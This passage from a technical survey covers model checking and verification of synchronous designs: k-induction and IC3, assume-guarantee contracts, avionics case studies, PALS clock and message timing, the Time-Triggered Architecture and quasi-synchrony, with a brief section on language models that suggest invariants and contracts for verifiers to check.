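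Property-directed reachability, usually known as IC3, searches for the missing information instead. For each number of rounds, it keeps a set of conditions that every state reachable within that many rounds satisfies. When a state that satisfies the conditions can lead to a violation, IC3 checks whether the system could have reached that state from one allowed a round earlier. If so, it repeats the check for the earlier state, and a chain that goes back to the start is a real error. If not, it adds a condition that excludes the state, simplified to exclude as many similar states as possible. When the conditions for two successive numbers of rounds become the same, they form an inductive invariant.

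In the bridge example, IC3 has to exclude the state in which robot 1 is on the bridge, robot 2 is waiting and the override is on. It can drop the positions from the new condition and keep only "the override is off", since this is true at the start and every round preserves it. This condition and the original property are inductive together.

Champion and colleagues find that IC3 can prove some properties that are not k-inductive for any k, while k-induction can prove others that IC3 has difficulty strengthening. Kind 2 therefore runs both at once, alongside programs that search for useful invariants. One of these programs starts by assuming that all the Boolean expressions it has collected from the design are equal. It then looks for runs that disprove this and splits the expressions into smaller groups until it can prove what remains. If a design uses unbounded integers or real numbers,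 no method can prove every true property, and the search may never end.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the model checker, which is a complicated program. Kind 2 can write out the k-inductive invariant it found as a certificate, which users can check with a separate solver. In an initial evaluation by Champion and colleagues, producing and checking certificates increased the running time by less than a factor of ten.

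### Equations that contradict each other

An instantaneous loop can make an inductive proof worthless. If a program contains the equation *x = not x*, no values satisfy the transition relation, so the design has no next round. The statement "every next round satisfies the property" is then true for any property. Engineers must rule out such contradictions before they trust the proof.

Lustre compilers do this by sorting the equations so that each one comes after those that define the current values it uses. If no such order exists, the compiler rejects the program. The bridge program passes because each robot reads the other's state through *pre*. It would also pass if only robot 1 read the other's current state, because the compiler could compute robot 2's move first, as in turn-taking. If each robot read the other's current state, neither equation could come first and the compiler would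 reject the program.

Benveniste and colleagues describe an even stricter option in SCADE, a commercial tool based on Lustre. The option forbids feeding a component's output back to its input without a delay, even if the equations inside the component would break the loop. SCADE can then compile each component separately, because the order of its equations no longer depends on where a designer uses the component.

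Some loops that Lustre rejects are harmless. Take the equations *x = c and y* and *y = c or x*. If c is true, y is true whatever x is, so x is true too. If c is false, x is false whatever y is, so y is false too. Esterel's compiler accepts such loops. It starts by treating the signals in the loop as unknown, works out what it can from the inputs, and checks that no signal stays unknown in any reachable state. Finding those states can take a lot of computation, but the analysis was useful in practice because some of Dassault Aviation's early designs contained legitimate loops once engineers put the parts together.

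### Proving each component alone

Even a good proof method can run out of time on a large design, so engineers can use contracts to divide the proof into smaller ones. A contract states what a component guarantees if its environment meets certain assumptions. Engineers can prove that each component meets its contract, and prove properties of the whole system from the contracts alone.

At the bridge, two guarantees are enough:

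- Robot 1 enters only after waiting, and only if robot 2 was not on the bridge in the previous round.
- Robot 2 enters only if robot 1 was away in the previous round.

If both robots were ever on the bridge together, there would be a first round in which this happened. If one was already there, the other broke its guarantee by entering. If both entered in that round, robot 1 must have been waiting in the previous round to satisfy its own contract and away to satisfy robot 2's, which is impossible. The argument is the same even if each controller contains a route planner with millions of states, as long as the controllers keep their guarantees.

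Most contracts also need assumptions. Champion and colleagues give the example of a component that averages two numbers. Its contract assumes that the first is no larger than the second and guarantees a result between them. Another component smooths a series of rising sensor readings by averaging each new reading with its previous output. Using the averaging contract here requires a proof that the previous output is no larger than the new reading. This follows from the smoothing component's guarantee in the previous round, that its output never exceeds the highest reading so far.

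Champion and colleagues also tested contracts on the control system of a medium-sized passenger aircraft, and Kind 2 verified all the components in about 400 seconds. When they removed most of the contracts and checked the system as a whole, Kind 2 had no result after two hours. In both cases, they had to replace the nonlinear arithmetic with simpler contracts because the solvers could not handle it.

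Contracts take work to write, and a contract that guarantees too little can make a correct system appear faulty. If that happens and the component has already passed its own check, Kind 2 can replace the contract with the component's actual equations and retry the proof. A contract can also be true only because its condition never occurs. "If the alarm sounds, the robot stops" holds for any robot whose alarm never sounds, so Kind 2 can check that the condition is reachable.

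Circular contracts are more dangerous. Suppose each of two robots has a contract to keep to the speed limit in a given round if the other does so in the same round. If both drive too fast, neither has broken its contract, because each robot's assumption was false. We therefore can't conclude from the two contracts that the robots keep to the limit.

A delay of one round solves this. Suppose each robot is guaranteed to keep to the limit in a round if the other did so in every earlier round. Round 1 has no earlier rounds, so both must keep to the limit. They must then do so in round 2 and every later round. Kind 2 has a related restriction, which lets a component's assumptions refer to its previous outputs but not its current ones. The simpler reason given in its manual is that the component's user can control only its inputs.

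People wrote the contracts described so far and came up with the idea for each proof. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) aims to automate more of this work. It proves that an inductive invariant for one component is enough to establish that component's contract, and gives rules for combining contracts and their invariants into a proof about the larger system.

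### Tools and compilers

Kind 2 is still under active development. Its website has documentation for version 3.0.0, and the January 2026 manual covers compiling Lustre to Rust.

AGREE, from the aerospace company Rockwell Collins (now Collins Aerospace), applies contracts to diagrams of a system's architecture. It uses model checkers such as Kind 2 to show that each component's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the components that feed it. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) describes how engineers used AGREE on a drug infusion pump, which must stop pumping when its reservoir is empty, and obtained a counterexample in less than a second. In the toolchain that Collins Aerospace (2025) describes, AGREE and a similar contract language called GUMBO cover the architecture, while other tools verify the code.

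At an earlier step, engineers can use NASA's FRET to write requirements in a restricted form of English, which it translates into temporal logic. FRET can then use Kind 2 or a similar checker to find out whether any component could satisfy all the requirements at once.

SCADE, now owned by Ansys, is the main industrial descendant of Lustre. In the 1980s, Aerospatiale and Merlin-Gerin needed safe software for the Airbus A320 and French nuclear power stations. They found nothing suitable on the market, so they built their own tools, and SCADE grew out of these. Its later uses, according to Benveniste and colleagues, include the flight controls of the Airbus A340-600 and the track control system of the Hong Kong subway. Certification authorities accept one of its code generators for safety-critical software.

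A property proved of Lustre equations may not hold for the machine code that runs on a robot, because the compiler may contain a mistake. Researchers at Inria therefore developed Vélus, a Lustre compiler whose correctness they proved with the proof assistant Coq. It passes its output to CompCert, a C compiler that has its own correctness proof. Together, the proofs guarantee that the machine code produces the outputs the equations define in every round, provided the program avoids errors such as division by zero. They don't cover how long a round takes, so engineers still need to calculate the worst-case execution time.

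A proved property can also fail in the code if the proof and the code use different arithmetic. The total of positive inputs stays positive if integers have no upper limit, but on a 32-bit machine it eventually overflows and can become negative. Kind 2 can model machine integers if an engineer chooses them when writing the program.

### What model checking found in aircraft software

In *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (2010), Miller, Whalen and Cofer report how these methods worked on a cockpit display system from Rockwell Collins and on flight software for drones. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota had built a translator that turns designs drawn in Simulink or SCADE into Lustre and then into the input languages of several model checkers.

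| Design | Size in Simulink blocks | Reachable states per component | Properties checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window manager for cockpit displays | 16,117 | 9.8 × 10⁹ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ | 563 | 98 |
| Redundancy logic of a drone | 169 | 2.1 × 10⁴ to 6.0 × 10¹³ | 62 | 12 |
| Logic that computes a drone's actuator commands | over 2,000 | Not given | Limits on six commands | 5 |

The window manager decides which information appears on which cockpit display, including after a display fails. It uses only Boolean values and short lists of options, so decision diagrams could handle its enormous number of states. By the end of the project, the developers were checking the properties after every change to the design. The checking time also depended heavily on the translation. Simplifying the translated version of one model reduced it from over 29 hours to less than a second.

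The redundancy logic came from a Lockheed Martin drone. To compare model checking with testing, one team model-checked the logic and another wrote tests from the same requirements. The testers found no errors, but they spent only about half as much time, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the testing was not comprehensive. Of the twelve errors, none of the four most serious could affect the safety of flight, and three others concerned requirements that the developers had not implemented yet. Still, several errors involved failures that happened almost simultaneously or in unusual combinations, which tests rarely cover.

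The actuator logic was harder because it used floating-point numbers, which the model checker could not handle. The team converted them to integers and lost some precision, so a successful check no longer guaranteed that the original design was correct. The design was also too large to check at once, so the team verified the smallest parts automatically and combined the results by hand. Simulink's ban on instantaneous loops between these parts ensured that the combined argument was not circular.

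The people who developed the translator reported these results, for designs that suited it. Adoption has been slower than the article's title suggests. In *Creating Better System Models* (2025), Kahn, Srinivasan and colleagues blame a lack of commercial tools, poor integration with the software engineers already use, and results that are hard to understand. In his abstract for CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), Darren Cofer, who co-wrote the 2010 article, still described barriers to adoption in defence and aerospace.

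### Invariants and contracts from language models

Writing invariants and contracts takes expertise, and researchers have begun to give the task to language models. Invariants are safer to delegate than contracts, because a model checker won't accept a false invariant. *Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to hardware designs. A language model suggests invariants for an inductive proof, a formal tool checks them, and the researchers prompt the model again if the invariants fail. They report success with enough repeated prompting.

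Language models may do better when they suggest parts of an invariant instead of writing all of it. *Guiding Likely Invariant Synthesis on Distributed Systems with Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods on eight distributed systems modelled in a language for asynchronous processes. OpenAI's o3 was less effective than a conventional method when it wrote whole invariants. A combined method, in which the model only suggested simple conditions for another program to assemble, did much better than o3 alone. Newer models might narrow that gap.

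Contracts are riskier because a component can satisfy a contract that misstates what its users need. *Towards Trustworthy Integration of Generative AI in the MBSE Development Lifecycle* (Tahat, Amundson and colleagues, 2025) presents AGREE-Dog, a Collins Aerospace assistant that explains the counterexamples AGREE finds and suggests repairs, which AGREE then checks. The developers inserted faults into a model of a self-driving car in 13 scenarios, and report that every scenario ended with a valid model, meaning one that passed AGREE's checks. But they warn that some suggested repairs violate the system's requirements, so the assistant also has to compare repairs with those requirements.

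A year later, the company tried to produce contracts directly from English. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes giving OpenAI's Codex 37 pages of requirements for an infant incubator, taken from a longer document. On its own, Codex worked for over 33 minutes and failed to complete a single block of GUMBO contracts. With reusable rules for translating requirements and feedback from a verifier called Logika, it wrote more than 40 contracts, and the incubator's code passed verification.

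The rules may have helped less than this suggests, because the successful demonstration used a newer version of the model and the researchers developed the rules on the same incubator they tested them on. Logika can confirm that the code satisfies the contracts, but someone still has to compare each contract with the English requirement behind it.

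## How much does verification shrink when one system is modelled both ways?

The five components that never interact had 3,125 global states under asynchronous execution and 5 in lock-step. We can't expect the same reduction in real designs, whose components exchange messages and sometimes fail. A few research groups have therefore modelled one design both synchronously and asynchronously and compared how much work each model took to verify.

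### Two cabinets and one active side

The most detailed comparison uses an avionics system that Steven Miller and Darren Cofer specified at Rockwell Collins. The aircraft carries its computers in two separate cabinets, so that damage to one leaves the other intact. The cabinets, called side 1 and side 2, must agree on which is active. Either side can fail and later recover, and the pilot can request a switch.

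In every round, the environment produces five yes-or-no values: whether each side has failed, whether each side is fully available, and whether the pilot is requesting a switch. Whether a side is fully available depends on other aircraft components that it needs. The two sides never fail at once, and a failed side is never fully available, which leaves 16 combinations. Each side also sends the other a message identifying the side it treats as active, which arrives one round later.

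Meseguer and Ölveczky, in *Formalization and Correctness of the PALS Architectural Pattern for Distributed Real-Time Systems*, modelled the system synchronously in the specification language Maude and asynchronously in Real-Time Maude, its extension for timed systems. In the asynchronous model, a software wrapper around each side stores incoming messages until the next round starts, then applies the same rule as the synchronous model. Messages can arrive in any order within a round. The rest of the model is as simple as possible, with perfect clocks and computations that take no time.

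The comparison of the two models uses a single invariant, that a failed side sends only the value 0. It also includes simpler environments with fewer possible failures, to show how the verification work grows.

| Failures allowed | Synchronous | Asynchronous, no delay | Asynchronous, delay of 0 or 1 time unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 states, 0.04 s | 243,360 states, 30 s | 349,856 states, 52 s |
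| Side 2 only | 107 states, 0.1 s | 1,041,376 states, 190 s | 1,496,032 states, 420 s |
| Either side | 185 states, 0.2 s | 3,047,832 states, 2,000 s | Aborted after two hours |

In the full system without delays, the asynchronous model has about 16,500 times as many states as the synchronous one. Meseguer and Ölveczky attribute the difference mainly to the ten messages in each round, which can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. The wrapper doesn't record the order of arrival, so many of these orders pass through the same states. But at any moment each message has either arrived or not, which allows up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and these multiply with the message contents and the states of the two sides.

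Bae, Ölveczky and colleagues write in *Synchronous AADL and its Formal Analysis in Real-Time Maude* that model checking became impossible as soon as messages could take one time unit. In their table, however, both of the simpler cases finished, and the delay added only about 44 per cent to the number of states in each. If the full system grew by the same proportion, it would have around 4.4 million states. The operating system aborted the full system's run, probably because it needed more memory than the server's 8 gigabytes. A server with more memory might well have finished it.

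### What the five requirements revealed

The synchronous model was small enough that all five requirements listed by Miller and Cofer could be checked, in about 0.8 seconds each. Bae and colleagues later rewrote the design in a synchronous subset of AADL, an industrial modelling language for avionics and cars, where each check took 7 to 10 seconds. Several requirements turned out to be too strong. The first two apply only while neither side has failed, neither side's availability has changed and the pilot has made no request.

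| Requirement | What the design satisfies |
|---|---|
| Both sides agree on which is active | They agree in the same round or the next |
| A side that is not fully available is not active if the other side is fully available | Side 2 gives way within one round, but side 1 can take four |
| The pilot can always change the active side | A request works if both sides are fully available and no request came in the two previous rounds |
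| If one side fails, the other becomes active | It does so one round later |
| The active side changes only after a failure, a recovery, a change in availability or a request | True for side 1, and for side 2 except in some states of recovery from an error |

Some of these concessions are harmless. Messages between the sides take a round, so no design could make the sides agree immediately after every change. The four-round wait occurs because recovery favours side 1.

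The third requirement exposed a more serious problem. A side responds to the pilot only when the request signal changes from off to on, so it stores the signal's value from the previous round. If the pilot requests a switch while the other side is not fully available, the system can't grant the request but still stores the signal as on. If the other side becomes fully available in the next round and the pilot is still requesting the switch, the system ignores the request because the signal hasn't changed. It keeps ignoring the request until the signal has been off for a while.

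Rounds in the AADL model last two milliseconds. If the button sends its signal for as long as the pilot holds it down, one press lasts for many rounds, and a press that starts a moment too early has no effect. This fault does not depend on the order in which messages arrive, so the model with 185 states was enough to find it.

Nobody checked the five requirements on the asynchronous model. Meseguer and Ölveczky instead proved that results about the synchronous design carry over to the version with wrappers, as long as the network and clocks stay within known limits.

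### A fault that only the asynchronous model showed

*A Methodology for the Design and Verification of Globally Asynchronous/Locally Synchronous Architectures* (Miller, Whalen and colleagues, 2005) reports an earlier comparison, which Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota carried out for NASA. They modelled a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired values and computes pitch and roll commands. The aircraft has two copies of the system, left and right. Normally only one, the pilot flying side, supplies commands, and the pilot can swap the roles with a transfer switch. During critical phases such as the approach, the system can enter independent mode, in which both copies supply commands.

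The team wanted to prove three properties:

- At least one side is always active.
- Exactly one side is the pilot flying side.
- In independent mode, both sides are active.

In the synchronous model, the first property always holds. The other two can fail for one round, because each side learns of the other's changes a round late. The safety engineers accepted this, so the team proved a weaker version, □(¬P ⇒ ○P), where P is the original property and ○ means "in the next round".

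For the asynchronous model, the team gave each side and each communication channel its own clock, with no limit on how fast or slowly it could run. The first property still holds, but a limit of one round no longer makes sense for the others. The team instead required P to become true again within one communication cycle, which is the time a channel needs to pass on the change plus the time until the receiving side next runs. This sets no limit in milliseconds, and the formula has to refer to four clocks. Such formulas are easy to get wrong. The published one joins the conditions for the two sides with "or", so any step in which only one side runs satisfies it automatically, which makes it weaker than the description in the text.

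The check still exposed a fault. A side gives up the flying role when it sees the other side's status change from "not flying" to "flying", and it can miss that change:

1. The left side is flying. The pilot presses the transfer switch, and the right side takes over and notifies the left.
2. The left side receives the message and gives up the role.
3. The pilot presses the switch again, and the left side takes the role back. The right side's clock has not ticked in the meantime, so the right side never received the message that the left had given up.
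4. When the right side next runs, the left side's status is "flying", just as it was before. The right side detects no change and keeps the role.

Both sides are now flying, and pressing the switch again doesn't help, because only a side that is not flying responds to it. The team added an acknowledgement signal, which stops a side from responding to the switch until both sides have completed the previous transfer. With this change, the weaker property holds.

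The fault can't occur in the synchronous model, where both sides run in every round and receive every message. The extra signal would be unnecessary on machines that keep to common rounds, but if the machines had independent clocks, a proof from the synchronous model would have given the engineers false confidence. Miller and colleagues doubt that they would have found the fault without a model checker.

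They conclude that the asynchronous properties were weaker and harder to state, and that the design needed considerable extra logic to satisfy even these. They recommend synchronous models wherever possible. But they give no state counts or running times, so we can't tell from their study how much the verification shrank. They attribute much of the difficulty to the unconstrained clocks. Real clocks usually have a known period and drift, and a model with those limits would lie somewhere between the two they compared.

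### Three controllers and a balanced rod

*FTOS-Verify* (Cheng, Buckl and colleagues, 2009) reports running times for fault-tolerant controllers. The tool checks whether a design's protective mechanisms can cope with the faults its designers expect. In the main case study, three controllers keep a rod balanced upright. They exchange their results and vote on which controllers are faulty, and a controller that passes the vote supplies the output. The designers assume that at most one controller is faulty at a time.

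In each period, every controller works through the same list of actions, but at its own pace. Cheng and colleagues require that when a controller starts to read the others' values, all the messages meant for that reading have arrived and none meant for a later one have. They prove that, under this condition, each controller goes through the same sequence of states as in lock-step, apart from pauses. A lock-step model is therefore enough to verify the asynchronous controllers.

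The theorem covers only properties of a single controller's own variables. It also excludes formulas that use "next", since a pause changes which state comes next. The first restriction matters less than it might seem, because each controller stores copies of the values it receives from the others.

The tool found a fault in the voting design. In one period, the first controller receives a bad sensor reading, which corrupts the running total of errors it uses in later calculations. The other two controllers outvote it. In the next period, its sensor works again, but the second controller's sensor fails. The first controller still computes a wrong result because its total is corrupted. If the two wrong results agree, they outvote the correct third controller, and the system takes its output from the first. This can happen even though only one sensor is faulty at a time, as the designers had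 assumed. The proposed repair lets the controllers exchange their running totals and correct the one that differs.

Finding a counterexample took nearly 60 seconds in the simplest case, and proofs for similar designs took at most 250 seconds. An earlier version of the tool, which did not use the timing condition, produced no result within 60 minutes even for the simplest case. That suggests the later version was at least 60 times faster, but the two versions also used different model checkers. The earlier one used SPIN, which normally examines states one at a time, and the later one used Cadence SMV, which handles sets of states symbolically. Cheng and colleagues don't separate the effect of the new model checker from that of synchrony.

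### How much the numbers prove

The factor of 16,500 from the active-standby system is the only large ratio here that comes from state counts. Both models contain the same synchronous design, and the asynchronous one adds a wrapper that makes the design behave as if it ran in rounds. The extra states therefore come from checking the message handling again along with the application. The ratio doesn't measure how hard it would be to verify a system designed for asynchronous execution from the start. Such a system might need fewer messages, or it might need acknowledgements like those in the flight guidance system.

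Real-Time Maude was also slow at checking the asynchronous model, examining about 1,500 states per second. Three million states is a modest number for a model checker, and decision diagrams handled far more in the cockpit window manager. Slow tools can't fully explain the reduction, though, because Bae and colleagues report that Cofer and Miller found a similarly drastic one with SMV models of the same system.

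Partial-order reduction would probably greatly reduce the number of asynchronous states to check. The wrapper ends up with the same stored messages whatever order they arrive in, so a model checker could follow a single order, passing through 11 stages of delivery instead of up to 1,024 combinations. If the whole state count shrank in proportion, it would fall from about three million to about 33,000. This rough estimate suggests that much of the factor of 16,500 comes from repetition that a better tool could avoid. The asynchronous model would still have almost 180 times as many states as the synchronous one. Meseguer and Ölveczky accept that such techniques can partly limit the growth, but they did not try them.

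In other respects, the asynchronous model was too easy to verify, because it omitted clock skew and variation in computing time. Sha, Al-Nayeem and colleagues note in *PALS* that skew multiplies the cases a model checker has to examine. A more realistic model could therefore widen the gap again.

The systems are also very small. Each side of the active-standby system has at most 36 internal states, while Sha and colleagues point out that an aircraft has hundreds of networked computers. None of the studies measures how the gap between the synchronous and asynchronous models grows as engineers add components. Meseguer and Ölveczky varied only the environment, and between their simplest and fullest cases the synchronous model grew about fourfold and the asynchronous one about twelvefold. The gap widened as expected, but this doesn't establish that the same pattern holds for larger systems.

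The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Meseguer and Ölveczky helped to develop PALS, a method for running synchronous designs on separate machines, and their comparison supports it. Rockwell Collins supplied the example and part of the funding, and Miller and Cofer worked closely with the PALS team. Cheng and colleagues tested their own tool. These interests may have influenced which systems the researchers chose and how much effort they put into the asynchronous versions. They don't make the state counts wrong, and Meseguer and Ölveczky published their complete models, so others can repeat the experiment.

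In a fair comparison, experienced engineers would design one synchronous and one asynchronous solution to the same task, such as keeping exactly one controller active. Both designs would have to meet the same safety requirements, including the same time limits in milliseconds. Verifiers would check both on the same computer, using the best available reduction techniques for each and assuming realistic message delays and clock skew. The work counted for the synchronous design would include proving that the machines keep to their rounds, although engineers can reuse that proof for other designs. Repeating the experiment with more and more controllers would show whether the saving grows.

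None of the three studies meets these conditions, and there still seems to be no comparison that does. The active-standby system would be a good place to start. Bae and colleagues have already modelled a synchronous version with three sides and proved in about six seconds that no more than one side is ever active, but they did not build an asynchronous version to compare it with.

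## How can machines with separate clocks behave synchronously, and what does it cost?

The clocks of separate computers never agree exactly, and message delays vary, so the computers don't keep to common rounds by themselves. PALS (physically asynchronous, logically synchronous), the method behind the active-standby comparison, lets them run a synchronous design.

Sha and colleagues describe the fault that PALS has to prevent. Suppose two machines each start a new round whenever their own clock reaches a multiple of the period, and the first machine's clock is slightly fast. The first machine starts round 8 and sends a message, which arrives while the second is still in round 7. The second machine then uses the message a round too early, which could not happen if both clocks were perfect.

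### PALS step by step

Engineers first establish limits on the clocks, the network and the software. Every clock stays within ε of true time, every message takes between μmin and μmax to arrive, and every component needs at most αmax to read its inputs, compute and produce its outputs. Each component runs inside a software wrapper, which does the following in every round:

1. When the local clock reaches the start of the round, the wrapper gives the component all the messages in its input buffer and empties the buffer.
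2. The component computes its new state and its outputs.
3. The wrapper sends the outputs once the component has finished and at least 2ε − μmin has passed since the start of the round.
4. The wrapper stores incoming messages, in whatever order they arrive, until the next round starts.

The wait in step 3 prevents messages from arriving too early. One clock can be ε fast and another ε slow, so two machines can start the same round up to 2ε apart. A message takes at least μmin to arrive, so the sender has to wait for the remaining 2ε − μmin.

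The period T must also be long enough that no message arrives too late. In the worst case, the sender's clock is slow, so it starts the round ε late. It then computes for αmax or waits for 2ε − μmin, whichever is longer, and its message takes μmax to arrive. The receiver's clock is fast, so it starts the next round ε early. This gives the condition

T ≥ μmax + 2ε + max(2ε − μmin, αmax)

Suppose ε is 1 millisecond, μmin is 0.5, μmax is 5 and αmax is 10. The wait is 1.5 milliseconds, which is shorter than the computing time, so T must be at least 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 milliseconds. With this period, the worst case just works:

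| True time since the round's nominal start | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | The machine with the slowest clock starts the round |
| 11 ms | It finishes computing and sends its message |
| 16 ms | The message arrives |
| Just after 16 ms | The machine with the fastest clock starts the next round |

With perfect clocks, the period could be 15 milliseconds, so clock skew adds only 2 milliseconds here. If the clocks were poorer and ε were 6 milliseconds, the wait would be 11.5 milliseconds and the period 28.5 milliseconds.

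Meseguer and Ölveczky prove that no shorter period is safe for a system that relies on these waits and limits. They suggest that numbering messages by round could make the wait unnecessary, because a receiver could put an early message aside. With ε at 6 milliseconds, removing the wait would reduce the period to 27 milliseconds.

Small errors in the timers can break the method. Some synchronisation programs correct a slow clock by making it jump forward. In an example from Meseguer and Ölveczky, a timer should go off every 10 time units, but the clock jumps from just below 10 to 11.9. If the wrapper sets the timer for another 10 units, the timer goes off at 21.9 instead of 20, and such errors can add up. The wrapper therefore has to subtract the overshoot each time it resets the timer.

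Steiner and Rushby found two more problems when they checked the original version of PALS with a proof assistant. If the clocks are so closely synchronized that 2ε is less than μmin, the formula gives a negative wait, which would require a machine to send its message before the round starts. Later versions use zero instead. The original also assumed that local clocks measure short intervals exactly. A clock that runs fast by one part in 10,000 ends a 1.5-millisecond wait 0.15 microseconds early. Even an error this small makes the proof fail unless the wait includes a correction for it.

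Sensors also need a wrapper, because a reading sent directly to two backup controllers might reach one just before a round starts and the other just after, and their states could diverge. Sha and colleagues therefore pass all outside messages through an extra machine that forwards them at the start of its next round. A reading can then wait almost two periods, or about 34 milliseconds in the example, before a controller uses it.

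### Why a proof about the synchronous design carries over

In the example, 16 milliseconds after the nominal start of each round, all the messages of that round have arrived and no machine has started the next one. Meseguer and Ölveczky call this a stable state, in which every input buffer is full, every output buffer is empty and no message is in transit. The components' local states and the contents of their input buffers then correspond exactly to one state of the synchronous design.

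Their main theorem is that this correspondence is a bisimulation. Whenever the synchronous design can move from one state to another in a round, the distributed system can move between the corresponding stable states, and vice versa. In the proof, each machine starts from a stable state, reads one message for each of its inputs, the same messages as in the synchronous design, and applies the same rule to them. Their arrival order doesn't matter, because the wrapper hands them over together. The waits and the period ensure that all the new messages arrive before any machine starts the next round, so the system reaches another stable state. Sha and colleagues had proved a similar result for deterministic components, and the bisimulation also covers components that can move to any of several next states.

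As a result, the stable states satisfy the same temporal properties as the synchronous design, including safety and liveness properties, properties that use "next", and properties about which choices remain open. The formulas need translation before they apply to the whole distributed system, because it takes many small steps between two stable states. "P always holds" becomes "P holds in every stable state", and "P holds next" becomes "P holds in the next stable state".

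The theorem doesn't guarantee that a property holds in the middle of a round. Suppose a bridge design lets robot 1 leave and robot 2 enter in the same round. In lock-step, the robots are never on the bridge together. On real machines, robot 2 can start the round up to 2 milliseconds before robot 1, so both can briefly be on the bridge. The bridge rule proved earlier avoids this because it always leaves a full round between one robot's departure and the other's entry. With a period of 17 milliseconds, the two events are at least 15 milliseconds apart.

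The theorem also assumes that every message arrives and no machine crashes. Sha and colleagues left fault tolerance out of PALS because different parts of an aircraft need different levels of reliability, and engineers can add a suitable mechanism to each. The synchronous design must include those mechanisms for the proof to cover failures.

### The Time-Triggered Architecture and its network

An older approach, the Time-Triggered Architecture (TTA), uses a global schedule to control access to the network and also limits when important events may happen. Hermann Kopetz, who developed this idea, compares these events to trains. If a train leaves every hour, a passenger can tell which train it is even if the train and the passenger's watch are both five minutes off. If trains left every fifteen minutes, the same errors could lead the passenger to mistake one train for another.

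TTA divides time into ticks that are longer than the greatest difference between any two clocks. Two machines' timestamps for the same event can therefore differ by at most one tick. If the timestamps of two events are only one tick apart, the order of the events is uncertain, but a difference of two ticks is enough to establish it. Kopetz's sparse time base therefore allows events during one tick and forbids them for the next four, so that all machines agree on the order of events separated by such a gap.

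The length of a tick depends only on the clocks, so machines can agree on the order of events even on a slow network. Steiner and Rushby point out that this advantage largely disappears if the machines run a synchronous design, because each round still has to last until all the messages have arrived. They conclude that TTA and PALS need the same guarantees from the network: synchronised clocks and an upper limit on message delays.

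Ordinary Ethernet and CAN, the network used in most cars, can't guarantee a limit on message delay if a machine is faulty. That machine might transmit constantly, or transmit over other machines' messages, and delay them indefinitely. Better software on the healthy machines can't solve this, because it can't stop the faulty machine from transmitting.

The remedy is a separate device, called a guardian, between each machine and the network. In AFDX, an aircraft network based on Ethernet, guardians limit how often a machine can transmit. In TTA, they let a machine transmit only at its scheduled times. A schedule takes more work to prepare than a rate limit, but it usually gives a smaller maximum delay. In the PALS formula, reducing μmax by a millisecond reduces the shortest possible period by a millisecond.

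### Machines that are only almost synchronous

Some systems don't synchronise their clocks. While consulting for Airbus, Paul Caspi noticed that engineers were distributing Lustre and SCADE designs over computers that ran independently at nearly the same rate. A computer might then run twice on the same message, or miss a message because a newer one had replaced it, but it would not fall far behind the others in a short time.

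Caspi turned this into a model called quasi-synchrony, in which no process runs more than twice between two successive runs of another, and every message takes exactly one step of the model. A model checker for synchronous programs can explore the orders in which the processes may run. *Simulation and Verification of Asynchronous Systems by means of a Synchronous Model* (Halbwachs and Mandel, 2006) shows how to express such systems in a synchronous language. The model activates each process only in some rounds, and extra inputs represent the nondeterministic choices.

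The model can leave out behavior that really occurs. *Soundness of the Quasi-Synchronous Abstraction* (Baudart, Bourke and Pouzet, 2016) gives an example with three processes, A, B and C. Suppose every message takes 4 milliseconds to arrive. A runs at 0 ms and sends messages to B and C, C runs at 2 ms and sends a message to B, and B runs at 5 ms.

- B has received A's message, so in the model B must run at a later step than A.
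- C ran before A's message reached it, so C must run no later than A.
- B ran before C's message reached it, so B must run no later than C.

No order satisfies all three conditions, so the model contains no run that corresponds to this one. A model checker could therefore prove that a system is safe even though this run leads to an accident. The example works for any delay greater than zero, because the processes can run closer together when the delay is shorter.

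Baudart and colleagues work out exactly when the model is reliable. If the connections between processes form no loops, even when their direction is ignored, every real run has a counterpart. If messages can travel around a loop in one direction, the shortest time between two runs of a process must be at least the maximum message delay multiplied by the number of connections in the longest such loop. Other loops are acceptable only under very strict conditions, such as messages that take no time at all. The rule about running at most twice adds a further condition:

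2Tmin + τmin ≥ Tmax + τmax

Here Tmin and Tmax are the shortest and longest times between two consecutive runs of a process, and τmin and τmax are the shortest and longest message delays. Suppose robots run every 19 to 21 milliseconds and messages take 0.5 to 5 milliseconds. The last condition holds easily. If each robot sends messages only to the next one in a ring, a ring of three needs at least 15 milliseconds between runs, which the 19-millisecond minimum satisfies, but a ring of five needs 25, which it doesn't. If three or more robots all send messages to each other, the model is unreliable however fast the network is. The model works for three sensors that report to a voter without receiving anything back, a common arrangement in safety-critical systems.

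Quasi-synchrony is also too permissive, because it lets one process get further and further ahead of another. A process that runs exactly twice for every run of another never breaks the rule, yet after a thousand runs it is 500 ahead. *Approximate Synchrony* (Desai, Seshia and colleagues, 2015) instead requires that the numbers of steps taken by any two processes never differ by more than Δ. Lock-step corresponds to Δ = 0, and full asynchrony has no limit. If the clocks never differ by more than β and a step lasts at least σ, then Δ = β/σ, rounded up, is enough to cover every real run. In a protocol for wireless sensors, the clocks differed by at most 120 microseconds and steps lasted 100 milliseconds, so Δ was 1.

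A protocol that synchronises clocks can't assume that they are already synchronised. Desai and colleagues solved this problem for IEEE 1588, a widely used standard in which machines first elect the best clock in the network. Each machine takes a step about once a second, with an error of at most a thousandth of a second. At that rate, a machine needs at least 1,502 steps to get two steps ahead of another. If the model checker shows that the election always finishes sooner, Δ = 1 covers every possible election. Otherwise, it repeats the check with a larger Δ.

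For a safety property of the election, Desai and colleagues compared this model with a fully asynchronous one:

| Network | Asynchronous | Approximately synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Line of 5 machines | 1.2 billion states, 7 h 12 min | 950,000 states, 35 min |
| Star of 5 | 24 billion states, 9 h 40 min | 580,000 states, 54 min |
| Random network of 5 | 9.2 billion states, 9 h 1 min | 5.5 million states, 1 h 44 min |
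| Ring of 5 | Out of memory | 48 million states, 3 h 44 min |
| Random network of 7 | Out of memory | 810 million states, 7 h 11 min |

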